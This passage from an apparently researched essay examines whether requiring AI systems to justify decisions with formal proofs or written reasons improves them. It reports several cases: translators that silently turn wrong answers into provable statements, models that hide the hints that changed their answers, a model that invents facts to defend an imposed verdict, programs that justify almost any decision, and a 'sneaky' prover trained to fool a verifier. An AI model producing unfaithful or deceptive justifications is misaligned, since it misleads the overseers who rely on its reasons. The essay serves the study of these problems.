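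As translators and provers improve, a missing proof becomes better evidence that the answer is wrong. If a system can prove 99% of right answers in some field, an answer it can't prove is probably suspect. The operator has to measure that percentage for each kind of problem.

### Which problems go without a proof?

In Bourigault and colleagues' experiment, average proved coverage fell from 44% on the easiest of five levels to 16% on the hardest. The accuracy of proved answers also fell, from 100% to 74%. Proved coverage was 31% in number theory, 23% in algebra and 19% in geometry, but only 5% in calculus and related topics. The selection is strong and partly follows subject matter rather than difficulty.

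Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, found a similar decline in how often translations were accepted. They built a collection of 5,560 formal problems by having models translate ordinary ones into Lean. Several language models then translated each Lean statement back into English and compared it with the original. These models unanimously accepted around 30% of the translations for high-school competition problems, but only 4.63% for HardMath, one of the sources of undergraduate-level problems.

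Yu and colleagues also tested 2025 provers on the finished collection. The best one proved 16% of the statements with 32 attempts at each. Another, an earlier Goedel prover, proved 50% of statements in undergraduate algebra but only 17% in high-school algebra, 2% in differentiation and none in integration. The researchers blame its training data. In a sample of 200 training problems, 68% were algebra or applied mathematics, while discrete mathematics, number theory and precalculus together made up less than 5%.

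These provers are now far out of date, but the pattern still matters because integration isn't inherently less provable than algebra. A system can have trouble writing proofs in a subject because its developers collected few examples from it, and an operator who sees few proofs in that subject may wrongly conclude that the system's answers there are weak.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. In proof-carrying code, the user's computer builds that statement from the program. When a language model writes the statement instead, the statement can be true and provable but have little to do with the question.

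Bourigault and colleagues examined the 314 statements that the general translator had written and Lean had proved. Software classed 40% as true arithmetic facts, 33% as other true statements, such as facts about divisors, and 23% as identities of the form X = X. One person then read 45 examples. All six arithmetic facts in that sample were faithful to the original problem, but none of the six other true statements or the identities were. Weighting these results by how common each type was, the researchers estimate that about 43% of the proved statements were faithful. This estimate is rough because the sample had few examples of each type and only one person read them.

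A typical failure came from a problem whose answer is 129. The translator wrote that there is a number n greater than 125 with n = 129. Lean can prove this instantly, but the statement omits the condition that made 129 the answer. The translator could have written an equally provable statement about 130.

Another problem asked for the side of a triangle inside a parabola. 88% of the solutions gave the right answer, 16√3, but its statement failed the type-check. Only 3% gave 16, which the translator turned into "16 = 16", and Lean proved it. The translator's instructions prohibited such identities and required a theorem that would be false if the answer were wrong.

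Even the faithful statements can omit a step in the reasoning. Bourigault and colleagues count 2 × 2003 − 1 = 4005 as faithful to the question about odd numbers. The proof confirms the arithmetic, but a reader still has to know that the nth odd number is 2n − 1.

#### Translators that repair mistakes

A translator can also turn a wrong claim into a true one. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) call this "silent correction" in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 correct steps from solutions to mathematical problems and had a language model slightly change each one to make it invalid. Other models judged about 98% of the changes successful. Eight translators then put the original and altered steps into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute each statement.

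A faithful translator should produce a provable statement for the original step and a refutable one for the altered step. Four specialised translators with 7 or 8 billion parameters often produced provable statements for both. In one altered problem, a step relied on a number x for which 3 to the power x equals 5. The translator restricted x to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies the equation, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the invalid step became provable. Given the original step, the same translator correctly allowed x to be any real number.

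Goedel was the most faithful of the four specialised translators overall, but it corrected errors most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training on provable statements has taught these translators to produce something provable. Goedel comes from the same project as the translator that raised the share of problems with a proof to 79% in an experiment by Bourigault and colleagues. They audited only the general translator's proofs, so it is unclear how many of the additional proofs were faithful.

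Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, silently corrected far fewer errors, so the problem is not inherent in translation. However, an operator who chooses a translator by how many proofs it yields may pick one that hides mistakes.

### Checking the statement as well as the proof

A proof can be about the wrong thing, so the formal statement also needs checking. The type-check is a weak test of meaning. In Yu and colleagues' project, 92% of translations passed it, but only 33% also passed every language model's comparison with the original problem. Twelve experts, whom the researchers rate at the level of International Mathematical Olympiad medallists, then reviewed the statements that had passed every automatic check and rejected 28% of them.

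Newer models still miss errors. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) tested several ways of checking Lean statements. Their own method combines language models with two mechanical checks. One puts numbers into a formula to see whether both sides agree. The other looks for empty theorems, for example by replacing the conclusion with an arbitrary one and testing whether the proof still works. If it does, the assumptions probably contradict each other.

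| Statements | Wrong among accepted, GPT-5.5 alone | Wrong among accepted, combined method | Correct ones flagged, GPT-5.5 alone | Correct ones flagged, combined method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 15.7% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 45.1% |
| Graduate mathematics | 4.4% | 1.9% | 11.4% | 38.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.0% | 14.7% |

Adding checks let fewer wrong statements through but held back more statements labelled correct. Some of those labels were mistaken, so the checks held back somewhat fewer correct statements than it appears. Experts reviewed the graduate-level statements that the combined method had flagged despite a "correct" label and found real defects in roughly two-thirds of them.

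Every language model in the study missed a flaw in one theorem about the points at which a certain function equals zero. The reference book lists these points by their distance from the origin, but the Lean version listed them by their horizontal position and assumed that this always increased. It doesn't, so no list could satisfy the assumptions, and the theorem was true only because it applied to nothing. The proof still compiled without an error, and only the check for empty theorems detected the flaw.

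Mei and Douglas are using their method to translate a reference work of 8,833 equations into Lean. So far their agents have stated 1,326 of the equations and completed proofs for 1,142, but only 641 have passed the checks for faithfulness. At least 501 equations have a finished proof of a statement that has not passed those checks. Some of these statements are probably fine and are waiting for a human decision. In this project, confirming that a statement is faithful has become a bigger obstacle than proving it.

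### The same questions with and without a solver

*Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closer than the experiments so far to showing how a model's answers change when it has to go through a formal system. Five models answered the same questions in two ways. In one, the model gave its answer directly. In the other, it wrote the question as a formal program, and Z3, software that solves logical problems, worked out the answer. The table gives accuracy on two tests of logical reasoning.

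| Model | ProofWriter, direct | ProofWriter, solver | FOLIO, direct | FOLIO, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81% | 58% | 93% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 94% | incomplete run | 93% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49% | 67% | 90% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 41% | 75% | 90% | 73% |

The solver helped three of the four models that had a complete run on ProofWriter. Flash Lite, the weakest, improved from 41% to 75%. Even o3-mini, which was already good, went from 55 mistakes to 29. Because every question counted, these gains reflect better answers, not just better sorting of right answers from wrong ones.

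On FOLIO, every model did worse with the solver, and o3-mini dropped from 95% to 50%. These tests used only about 110 FOLIO questions, but chance can't explain drops of this size.

FOLIO also tests logic, so the paper's abstract is misleading when it describes the contrast as one between logical and factual tasks. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the solver helps when a question states all its premises. FOLIO's questions state premises too, but people wrote them in varied, natural English, while software generated ProofWriter's from a small set of sentence patterns. The difference is probably largely due to how easily the wording translates into logic. That can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek V3 lost 23 points on ProofWriter as well.

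The solver also changed the kind of mistake that models made, though not always in the same direction. On FOLIO with the solver, o3-mini failed to confirm 47 of 67 true conclusions, while Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted all 42 false ones, 37 of which it had rejected when it answered directly. DeepSeek R1 made no mistakes without the solver on a third test, a version of ProntoQA that mixes true and false statements. With the solver, it got all 242 false statements right and all 258 true ones wrong, so a test with only false statements would have shown no errors.

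On StrategyQA, where questions depend on general knowledge, using the solver slightly improved o3-mini's results and made the other four models' results worse. Flash Lite's programs produced "yes" for 213 of the 219 questions whose correct answer was "yes", but also for 269 of the 281 whose correct answer was "no". The model has to supply the facts for these questions itself, and the solver can check only whether a conclusion follows from those facts, not whether they are true.

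The models in this study are all old, and stronger ones would translate better. The study also used the solver's answer even when the translation had gone wrong, whereas an operator could fall back on the direct answer. Ganguly and colleagues looked for warning signs in the programs that would show when to do so, and report that abstaining can remove between 14% and 100% of errors. The 100% comes from o3-mini on a sample of ProofWriter questions, where there was only about one error in 94 answers.

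### Proofs about software

Newer systems can prove far more than the older experiments suggest, as the 1,142 finished proofs in Mei and Douglas's project show. Software is a natural place to use that ability because proofs about it used to be so expensive that few projects attempted them. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took experts about 20 person-years. That proof showed that the code met a detailed description of what it should do. Proving only that a program can't crash with a memory error is a smaller task. If language models can write such proofs cheaply, owners who could never have afforded to verify their code could demand a proof.

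Suppose a model trying to prove a software library safe finds a bug and has to fix it before it can complete the proof. The requirement then makes some of the code safer, as well as separating safe code from unsafe code. This works well for software because a programmer can change the program until the proof succeeds. Someone answering a mathematical question can't change the facts, so they can only correct the answer or, as the specialised translators did, change the statement.

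To keep the proof manageable, the model might prove only that the library can't crash while it runs one task at a time on inputs up to a set size. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or several tasks running at once, and it wouldn't show that the library's results are correct.

Selection is likely here as well, favoring properties that are easy to define. Memory safety requires that code never read or write outside the memory it is allowed to use. This means much the same thing in every program, so people can apply one definition to hundreds of libraries, much as Necula's users applied one safety policy to every filter. Showing that a tax calculator follows the tax code is harder, because someone first has to write the relevant law in formal terms, and may get it wrong. Proofs of memory safety for hundreds of libraries would reveal little about how many useful properties lack a definition.

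### What has no formal statement?

Some properties lack a formal statement only because nobody has done the work of writing one. Specifying exactly which claims an insurer must pay within 45 days would take effort but is clearly possible. Other properties depend on judgements that people can't reduce to rules. Nobody has a formal definition of a confusing warning message, a harassing joke or a treatment worth trying for a patient in pain. A developer can write a substitute, such as a limit on message length or a list of banned words, and prove that the software respects it, but a message within the length limit can still confuse people.

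This resembles recasting a case so that an easier justification applies. It is particularly tempting with formal proof because a valid proof looks conclusive. A claims system with a proof that it "never refuses necessary treatment" would sound safer than one with a doctor's review, even if the proof defined "necessary" only by a list of billing codes.

An operator can demand proofs for only part of a decision. For a medical claim, software could prove that the claim arrived on time and that the payment follows from the price list, while a clinician decides whether the treatment makes sense. The proof saves the clinician time on the parts that rules cover well. But if the operator then cuts the clinician's hours, the parts that the proof doesn't cover get less attention than before.

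Attackers also adapt to what has been proved. If a library has a proof of memory safety for inputs up to a certain size, a sensible attacker will try larger ones or look for a flaw unrelated to memory. The library is still safer than it was, since the attacker has fewer ways in, but the remaining attacks will be concentrated on what the proof doesn't cover. Developers who test those areas less because the library is "verified" could lose some of the safety the proof added.

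## Does stating reasons change the judgement or only dress it up?

A formal proof is valid even if its author started from the conclusion and worked backwards. Reasons in ordinary words give a weaker guarantee, so how they relate to the decision matters more. *Does Reason-Giving Affect Political Attitudes?* (Blumenau, 2025) contrasts two accounts of that relationship. In one, people form an opinion by averaging over the reasons that come to mind, so having to state reasons can change the opinion. In the other, people form the opinion first, from a gut reaction, and then look for reasons to defend it.

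A justification requirement can make a system's decisions better or worse if stating reasons changes what the system decides. If the system decides first and then finds reasons, the requirement can only block decisions the system can't justify, which helps only if wrong decisions are harder to justify than right ones.

### Jams, posters and university courses

The best-known evidence that giving reasons can spoil a judgement comes from Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991). They had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained experts had already judged. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the correlation with the experts' ratings was 0.11 for students who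 had explained their preferences and 0.55 for those who hadn't, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

In a second experiment, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups agreed less with expert opinion than did students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while rating many features makes the options seem more alike.

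Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home. Those who had to think about their reasons chose a different kind of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. The researchers proposed that people move towards whatever opinion follows from the reasons that are easiest to put into words. If so, a justification requirement can favour easily explained options even when nobody rejects any justification.

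The jam experiment had only 49 students, too few to show how large the effect is. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of them tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have been explaining a fading memory. Five students in an early version wrote about each jam right after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, though a sample of five proves very little. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to match what they had just written. Experts also have a vocabulary for jam that students lack, so the same judgement can be easier for some people to put into words than for others.

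Later evidence has not supported the bolder claim that people choose better when distracted from thinking about the choice at all. In one early study, 60% of people picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% after deliberating, but a later experiment with almost 400 people found no difference. The jam result is therefore a poor reason to distrust thinking in general.

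### Describing a face

Psychologists have tested much more thoroughly how describing a face affects people's ability to recognise it. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. People who then wrote a description of the robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated writing task. The researchers called this verbal overshadowing.

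*Contribution to Alonga et al (2014). Registered replication report* (Alogna, Attaya and Aucoin, 2014) describes two large attempts to repeat the result. Participants watched the 44-second video, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, and tried to find him in a line-up of eight photographs. Because of a mistake in the first protocol, participants did this task straight after the video, then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before seeing the line-up. Across 31 laboratories, describing the robber lowered correct identifications by only 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2). In the second attempt, participants did the crossword first, then the five-minute task, and saw the line-up immediately afterwards. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 laboratories found a drop.

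The effect is real, but researchers disagree about what the description changes. Describing the robber may just have made participants more cautious about choosing anyone. He was always in the line-up, so declining to choose was always wrong. Among participants who failed to pick him, those who had described him were 12 to 15 percentage points less likely to have picked an innocent person, and so more likely to have chosen no one.

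Brent Wilson and colleagues (2018) added line-ups without the robber to separate caution from poor memory. Participants who wrote a description after a 20-minute delay became worse at telling the guilty from the innocent. Their late descriptions contained fewer distinctive details and more that would have fitted everyone in the line-up. But Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, ran a similar experiment with 2,000 adults and found that describing the culprit did not reduce this ability. It still reduced correct identifications, because participants were more reluctant to choose anyone.

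If Holdstock and colleagues are right, describing a face in words mainly makes people abstain, which lowers coverage without making them worse at recognising faces. Whether that is harmful depends on what happens when no decision is made, as it does when a checker withholds a decision.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

Suppose a buyer is torn between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. An agent then shows her a third flat that costs slightly more than the nearby one and is slightly further from work. This gives her an argument for the nearby flat, which is both cheaper and closer to work than the third. People tend to be drawn to an option when a worse version of it is added, which psychologists call the attraction effect. People also tend to favour a middle option over two extremes, which is called the compromise effect.

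Simonson found in *Choice Based on Reasons* that the attraction and compromise effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their choices to others. This expectation apparently made them rely on whatever argument the set of options supplied. A claims reviewer who can approve twelve sessions of treatment, six or none might similarly favour six because nobody can call it extreme.

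Expecting to explain a decision can also improve it. In a 1999 review of this research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people learn before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, and when they don't know their audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, interested in accuracy and concerned with how people reach the decision rather than with a specific outcome. People who know the audience's view tend to adopt it, and people who have already committed to a decision tend to defend it. Accountability helps most with errors caused by carelessness, but it can make decisions worse when the wrong option is the easiest to defend, as in Simonson's experiments.

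These conditions fit the earlier finding that Chinese judges were less biased when they wrote their reasons before deciding. They give less reason for optimism about automated checks, because a checker that applies the same published standard to every case is like an audience with known preferences, and a developer can adapt a model to that standard.

Stating reasons sometimes seems to change nothing. Blumenau asked more than 4,000 people in the UK for their opinions on six political issues, and had half of them write down their reasons first. That half's opinions were no more stable over time and no less polarised than the other half's. They were slightly more consistent across issues in one sample, but not in a second.

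Blumenau's respondents may already have had opinions on these issues, whereas the students had to form a view of each jam on the spot. The respondents also had no audience to satisfy. His result is good evidence that writing reasons in private does little to change settled opinions, but it can't show whether the opinions became more accurate, since political questions rarely have an agreed right answer.

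### Language models that reason before answering

Language models generate text a piece at a time, and each piece can affect later ones. If a model writes its reasons before its answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning, the reasons can therefore influence the answer.

Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested written reasoning on tasks where verbal thinking makes people perform worse. In one task, models saw strings of letters that followed hidden rules, then judged whether new strings followed the same rules. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, was 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly, though reasoning may not explain the whole gap because the models may differ in other ways. Written reasoning also made models worse at matching faces and slower to learn categories with exceptions. On three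 other tasks where deliberation hurts people, it did not consistently hurt the models, perhaps because they don't share human limits such as a small working memory.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of tasks. In the studies it reviewed, written reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 14 points on symbolic tasks, 12 on mathematics and 7 on logic. The gain was under one point on everything else.

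Those models are now old, but reasoning still helps newer ones a great deal in mathematics. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had three models from 2025 judge whether answers to competition-style mathematics problems were right. The models judged 55% of the answers correctly when they had to reply at once, and 85% when they could write short notes first.

Outside mathematics, asking a newer model for reasons can make little difference. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, checked 500 factual claims against evidence. It was right 89.5% of the time when it gave the verdict first and 88.0% when it gave the justification first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Qwen3 reasons at length before it writes either part, so the order may hardly matter. In the earlier legal experiments by Katz and Zamir,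 asking for reasons also had little effect on three models' decisions. These studies did not test tasks involving faces or hidden rules, where written reasoning was once most harmful.

### A model that decides first

A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in any order, rather than from left to right, using the whole row as context at each step. Devasier used this to track when one such model, LLaDA-8B, reached its verdict on each claim. Even when the instructions put the justification first, the model filled in the verdict within the first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards.

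He then kept the verdict blank until the model had written a set share of the text.

| Share of the text written before the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2% |
| 25% | 86.6% |
| 50% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 71.9% |

The first quarter was mostly formatting, which explains why it did no harm. After that, the model often abandoned a correct initial verdict as it wrote. In one example, the evidence showed only that the US Senate had confirmed Amy Coney Barrett to the Supreme Court. The claim gave the correct date, but the model invented a different one in its justification and rejected the claim as a result.

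Devasier also gave the model a wrong verdict and had it write a justification for it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the right answer. In the other 56%, the model defended the wrong verdict, usually with faulty logic (37%) and sometimes with invented facts (13%). When the model was given these justifications with telltale words such as "true" hidden, it chose the right verdict 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% for justifications written by people.

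The same model can therefore fit reasons to a verdict or change its verdict to fit the reasons, depending largely on which it completes first. The experiment tested only one small model, which was given the evidence and wrote justifications of about 48 tokens (words or parts of words). Making the model leave blank the word it was most confident about may also have disrupted how it normally works. But the experiment shows how requiring deliberation can harm a system whose first judgement is better than its explanations.

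### Reasons that leave out the cause

Researchers can test whether a rationale is faithful by planting a cue in a question, then checking whether it changes the model's answer and whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots cues such as a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, or a remark that the user favoured a certain answer. The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points. The models argued for the suggested answers on other grounds, and only one of the 426 explanations the researchers reviewed mentioned the cue.

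Reasoning models later did better, but they still usually failed to mention what had changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time.

An explanation that leaves out one cue can still be useful. Mayne and colleagues (2026) report in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that language models' explanations of their answers help to predict what the models will do. According to Zhu and colleagues, however, models' self-knowledge does not translate into justifications that people can verify.

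Earlier classifiers could hide a decision in the choice of words that a selector passed on, but a language model can write a complete and sensible argument that played no part in its answer. A checker who reads only that argument can't tell that it omits a cue. The researchers could tell because they had planted the cue and could ask the same question without it.

### A justification for almost any decision

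An unfaithful reason can also be true. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) describes a program built to defend whatever a risk-assessment system had decided about a defendant. Zhou and Joachims used the records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and kept 1,235 as test cases.

Each justification could cite up to two facts, such as the current charge or the number of earlier convictions, but not race, age or sex. Past records had to show that people who shared those facts were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than defendants in general. The program tested every combination and needed only one that supported the decision.

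| How the system decides who is high-risk | Decisions with an acceptable justification |
|---|---|
| Always correctly | 91.7% |
| By COMPAS, a commercial risk score | 91.5% |
| By the defendant's race | 88.2% |
| At random | 83.2% |

For 68% of defendants, acceptable justifications existed for both possible decisions. Someone with several earlier convictions may face a minor charge, so he can look dangerous in one comparison and safe in another. A system that sorted people by race could defend almost as many of its decisions as one that never made a mistake. The program also tested so many combinations that some would have passed by luck, and the defendant never learned how many it had tried.

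This check is also a weak filter. In their figures, an acceptable justification existed for the right decision in 92% of cases and for the wrong one in 77%. Suppose a system is wrong 30% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the cases. Withholding every decision that lacked an acceptable justification would lower its error rate only to about 26%, by the earlier formula for selective risk.

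Comparing justifications across cases is of limited help in detecting dishonest ones. For each justification, Zhou and Joachims measured what share of the other defendants it applied to had received the same decision. The average was 61% for the race-based system and 66% for the system that was always right. Honest justifications also contradict each other, because two facts are seldom enough to settle a case, so there is no obvious threshold for telling simplification from deceit.

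The clearest sign of discrimination came from justifications that an auditor could write. When these could include race and up to two other facts, the figure for the race-based system rose from 62% to 92%, while for the other systems it rose by less than two points. For this test, an auditor needs the cases and decisions but no reasons from the operator. A real system would probably use race less crudely, which would make the rise smaller and harder to interpret.

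### Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones?

Even a rationale that leaves out the real cause could help a reader catch mistakes. Zhu and colleagues call this "error verifiability" and measure it by having people or models judge whether an answer is right after reading its justification. They sort the answers into four groups by whether the answer is right and whether a rater would have judged it accurately without the justification. The score is the rater's average accuracy over the four groups. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything will also be right 90% of the time but score only 50%.

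In the human study, 19 students judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's working. Each figure rests on about 150 judgements, so the difference is roughly four judgements, which is no real evidence that the justifications did harm, and there is no sign that they helped.

Language models gained much more from the justifications when they had to judge immediately, with accuracy rising from 55% to 85%. Writing their own notes, without seeing any justification, raised their accuracy by the same amount. A justification may therefore help a hurried or less able checker but add little for one who can work the problem out.

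More accurate models did not make errors that were easier to spot. Zhu and colleagues studied wrong answers that a small open model gave to school mathematics problems and that raters would have accepted without a justification. When raters saw the justification, they caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on examples of preferred answers, and 60% afterwards. The researchers suspect that this training made every answer more fluent, including the wrong ones. Raters also tended to catch a smaller share of such errors from larger models than from small ones. This may be partly because strong models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where answers are harder to check whatever the justification looks like.

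The researchers then rewrote justifications from three small models without changing the answers. The table shows the range of score changes in percentage points.

| Change to the justification | Competition maths (MATH500) | School maths (GSM8K) | Academic knowledge (MMLU) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps | −1.0 to +3.0 | −4.7 to −1.7 | +0.2 to +3.7 | −1.4 to +2.2 |
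| Simpler language | −1.7 to +2.0 | −8.0 to −5.8 | 0.0 to +4.3 | −1.1 to +2.6 |
| Doubts added after comparison with other attempts | +2.4 to +6.1 | +2.7 to +8.3 | 0.0 to +3.6 | −6.9 to +0.7 |
| Notes from a stronger model's fact-check | not tested | not tested | +4.5 to +8.6 | +2.6 to +6.9 |

Making a justification tidier often did nothing, and on school mathematics it made errors harder to catch. Adding hedges where a model was least confident barely helped, and hedging every answer did about as well. Two methods worked reliably, each in its own field, and both added information that the original justification lacked. In mathematics, one method compared several attempts at the same problem, and disagreement between them exposed mistakes. For factual questions, the other had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each claim and flag the doubtful ones.

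These gains were modest, and the second method may not need the justification at all, since a model that can check every fact in it could check the answer directly. The justification is still useful if it breaks one hard question into several easier ones, but then it is the fact-checking that separates right answers from wrong ones.

### What a checker has to be able to do

When a system can try many justifications and submit the best, the checker sees the most convincing case the system found, even if the decision is wrong. Testing the checker on average justifications is therefore too easy.

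Devasier's forced verdicts give a rough idea of the skills a checker needs. In 44% of them, the justification contradicted the verdict, so a checker could have caught the error by comparing the two. Another 13% relied on invented facts, which a checker could have caught by also comparing the justification with the evidence. A further 37% could have been caught only by someone able to follow the argument and find the faulty step. The experimenter imposed these errors, however, and a model's own mistakes may come with more consistent justifications.

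Reading a single case closely is still not enough when true facts support either decision, as they did for most defendants in Florida. The checker then needs some control over which reasons the system may choose. An operator could fix the relevant comparisons before any cases arrive, or require the system to disclose how many comparisons it tried. The checker also needs access to other cases, to see whether the system follows the same reason when that reason supports the opposite decision. Precedent constrains judges in a similar way, and has the same disadvantage for people whose cases are unusual.

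An operator can test whether a checker is good enough by using cases with known answers. For each case, the model writes the best justifications it can, one for the right decision and one for a wrong one, and the checker judges both without being told which is which. The operator should count the results separately for cases that are easy to articulate and cases that are hard to articulate.

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of right decisions and 40% of wrong ones in easy cases, but 50% of right decisions and 45% of wrong ones in hard cases. If the model errs in 5% of easy cases, the requirement lowers the error rate among accepted decisions to about 2%. If the model errs in 15% of hard cases, the rate falls only to about 14%, and half of the right decisions go to the fallback. The operator would do better to drop the requirement in hard cases or find a checker who can see more than the justification.

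## What does a model learn when only checkable work is rewarded?

Building a check into training changes the model itself, whereas a check on finished decisions can only discard some of them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward depends on a checker accepting the reasoning, the model may learn to explain itself better, or it may learn to avoid whatever it can't explain. It could then keep that habit after training, even where nobody asks for reasons.

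### A game between a prover and a verifier

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI models to write legible (easy to check) solutions. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems with known answers. A much smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. In the main experiment, the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth of the prover's computing power.

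Training alternated between the two models:

1. The prover writes several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones.
3. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it earns the most for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
4. The new solutions join the verifier's training examples, and the next round starts from fresh copies of both models.

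Without the sneaky role, the verifier would see only honest mistakes and would be easier to fool. The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates had to paint 1,150 square feet with paint that covered 400 square feet a gallon. The solution's only error was to give 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three and each paid $100 instead of $75.

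The reward that worked best prioritized being convincing over being correct. The table applies this reward's rule to four solutions by the helpful prover, using invented scores.

| Solution | Verifier's score compared with the average | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Wrong but fairly convincing | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.4 | −1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing | −0.6 | −1 |

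A correct solution that the verifier can't check receives a larger penalty than a wrong one that the verifier rates as plausible. Training therefore makes the prover less likely to use correct methods that are hard to check, and it can favour an easier wrong answer over a difficult correct one.

Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first. The helpful and sneaky solutions then quickly developed different styles. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors.

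### Readable solutions and lost accuracy

To measure legibility, the researchers gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct, and collected about 16,000 judgements. They left out problems that the model always got right or always got wrong.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that a model rewarded only for correct answers became much more accurate, but its solutions became harder to read. It began solving each problem in several ways, and later its text became largely unintelligible even when the answer was right. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less optimised ones. They struggled most with problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

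People judged solutions from the helpful prover trained with the game as accurately as they had judged the original model's. But the game achieved only about half the accuracy gain of training for correct answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts accuracy at about 60% with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone, a 20-point difference known as the legibility tax.

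Making solutions legible may reduce accuracy less than these results suggest. The researchers could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read. They also used the same text as both the model's working and its justification, so a model that needed messy working to reach an answer couldn't tidy it up afterwards.

The tax could also be larger in other fields. School mathematics is a favourable test because its solutions are fairly standard and people are used to writing them down. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits only fields where words can support a conclusion, unlike recognising a face.

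The verifier's ability matters too. When the verifier was a tenth as large as the one in the main experiment, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated into repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool over the rounds. Different training settings might have fixed either problem, but a very weak verifier may be unable to check some solutions, however clearly the prover writes them.

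### Solve first, translate afterwards

Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from explaining the solution. They first train a solver only to get answers right, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites each solution for a small verifier. The translator also has a "sneaky" role, arguing for wrong answers.

The translator gets the same penalty for changing the solver's answer as for writing a less convincing proof than usual. So it can't gain by switching to an answer that is easier to justify, the way the helpful prover in the original game sometimes could.

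| System | Accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

By this measure, the translator removed almost all of the tax, which was nearly 35 points in this experiment. The comparison somewhat favors the translator, because the ordinary prover had to write its proof without any space to reason first. Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of the prover's poor score. The models were also small and date from 2023 and 2024.

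No human judged whether the translations were easier to check. They became shorter and better structured, but a proof like that can still contain an error that is hard to spot. A translation may also use a different argument from the solver's, so it can justify the answer without being a faithful account of how the solver reached it.

Some correct solutions may be hard to translate. Suppose the solver finds an answer by a long search that nobody can summarise. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it will almost certainly give the same answer here, but the verifier may reject the proof. Under a justification requirement, the case would then go to the fallback, even though the answer was correct.

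The 56.9% includes all correct answers, whether or not the verifier accepted their proofs. If the verifier accepted, say, 80% of those proofs, the system would give correct, accepted answers to about 46% of the problems. In that case, the translator would have turned part of the legibility tax into a loss of coverage.

That is still an improvement for the operator, because the solver keeps its ability. The operator can see which answers failed the check and send them to a person. A prover that has stopped using hard-to-explain methods doesn't produce those answers.

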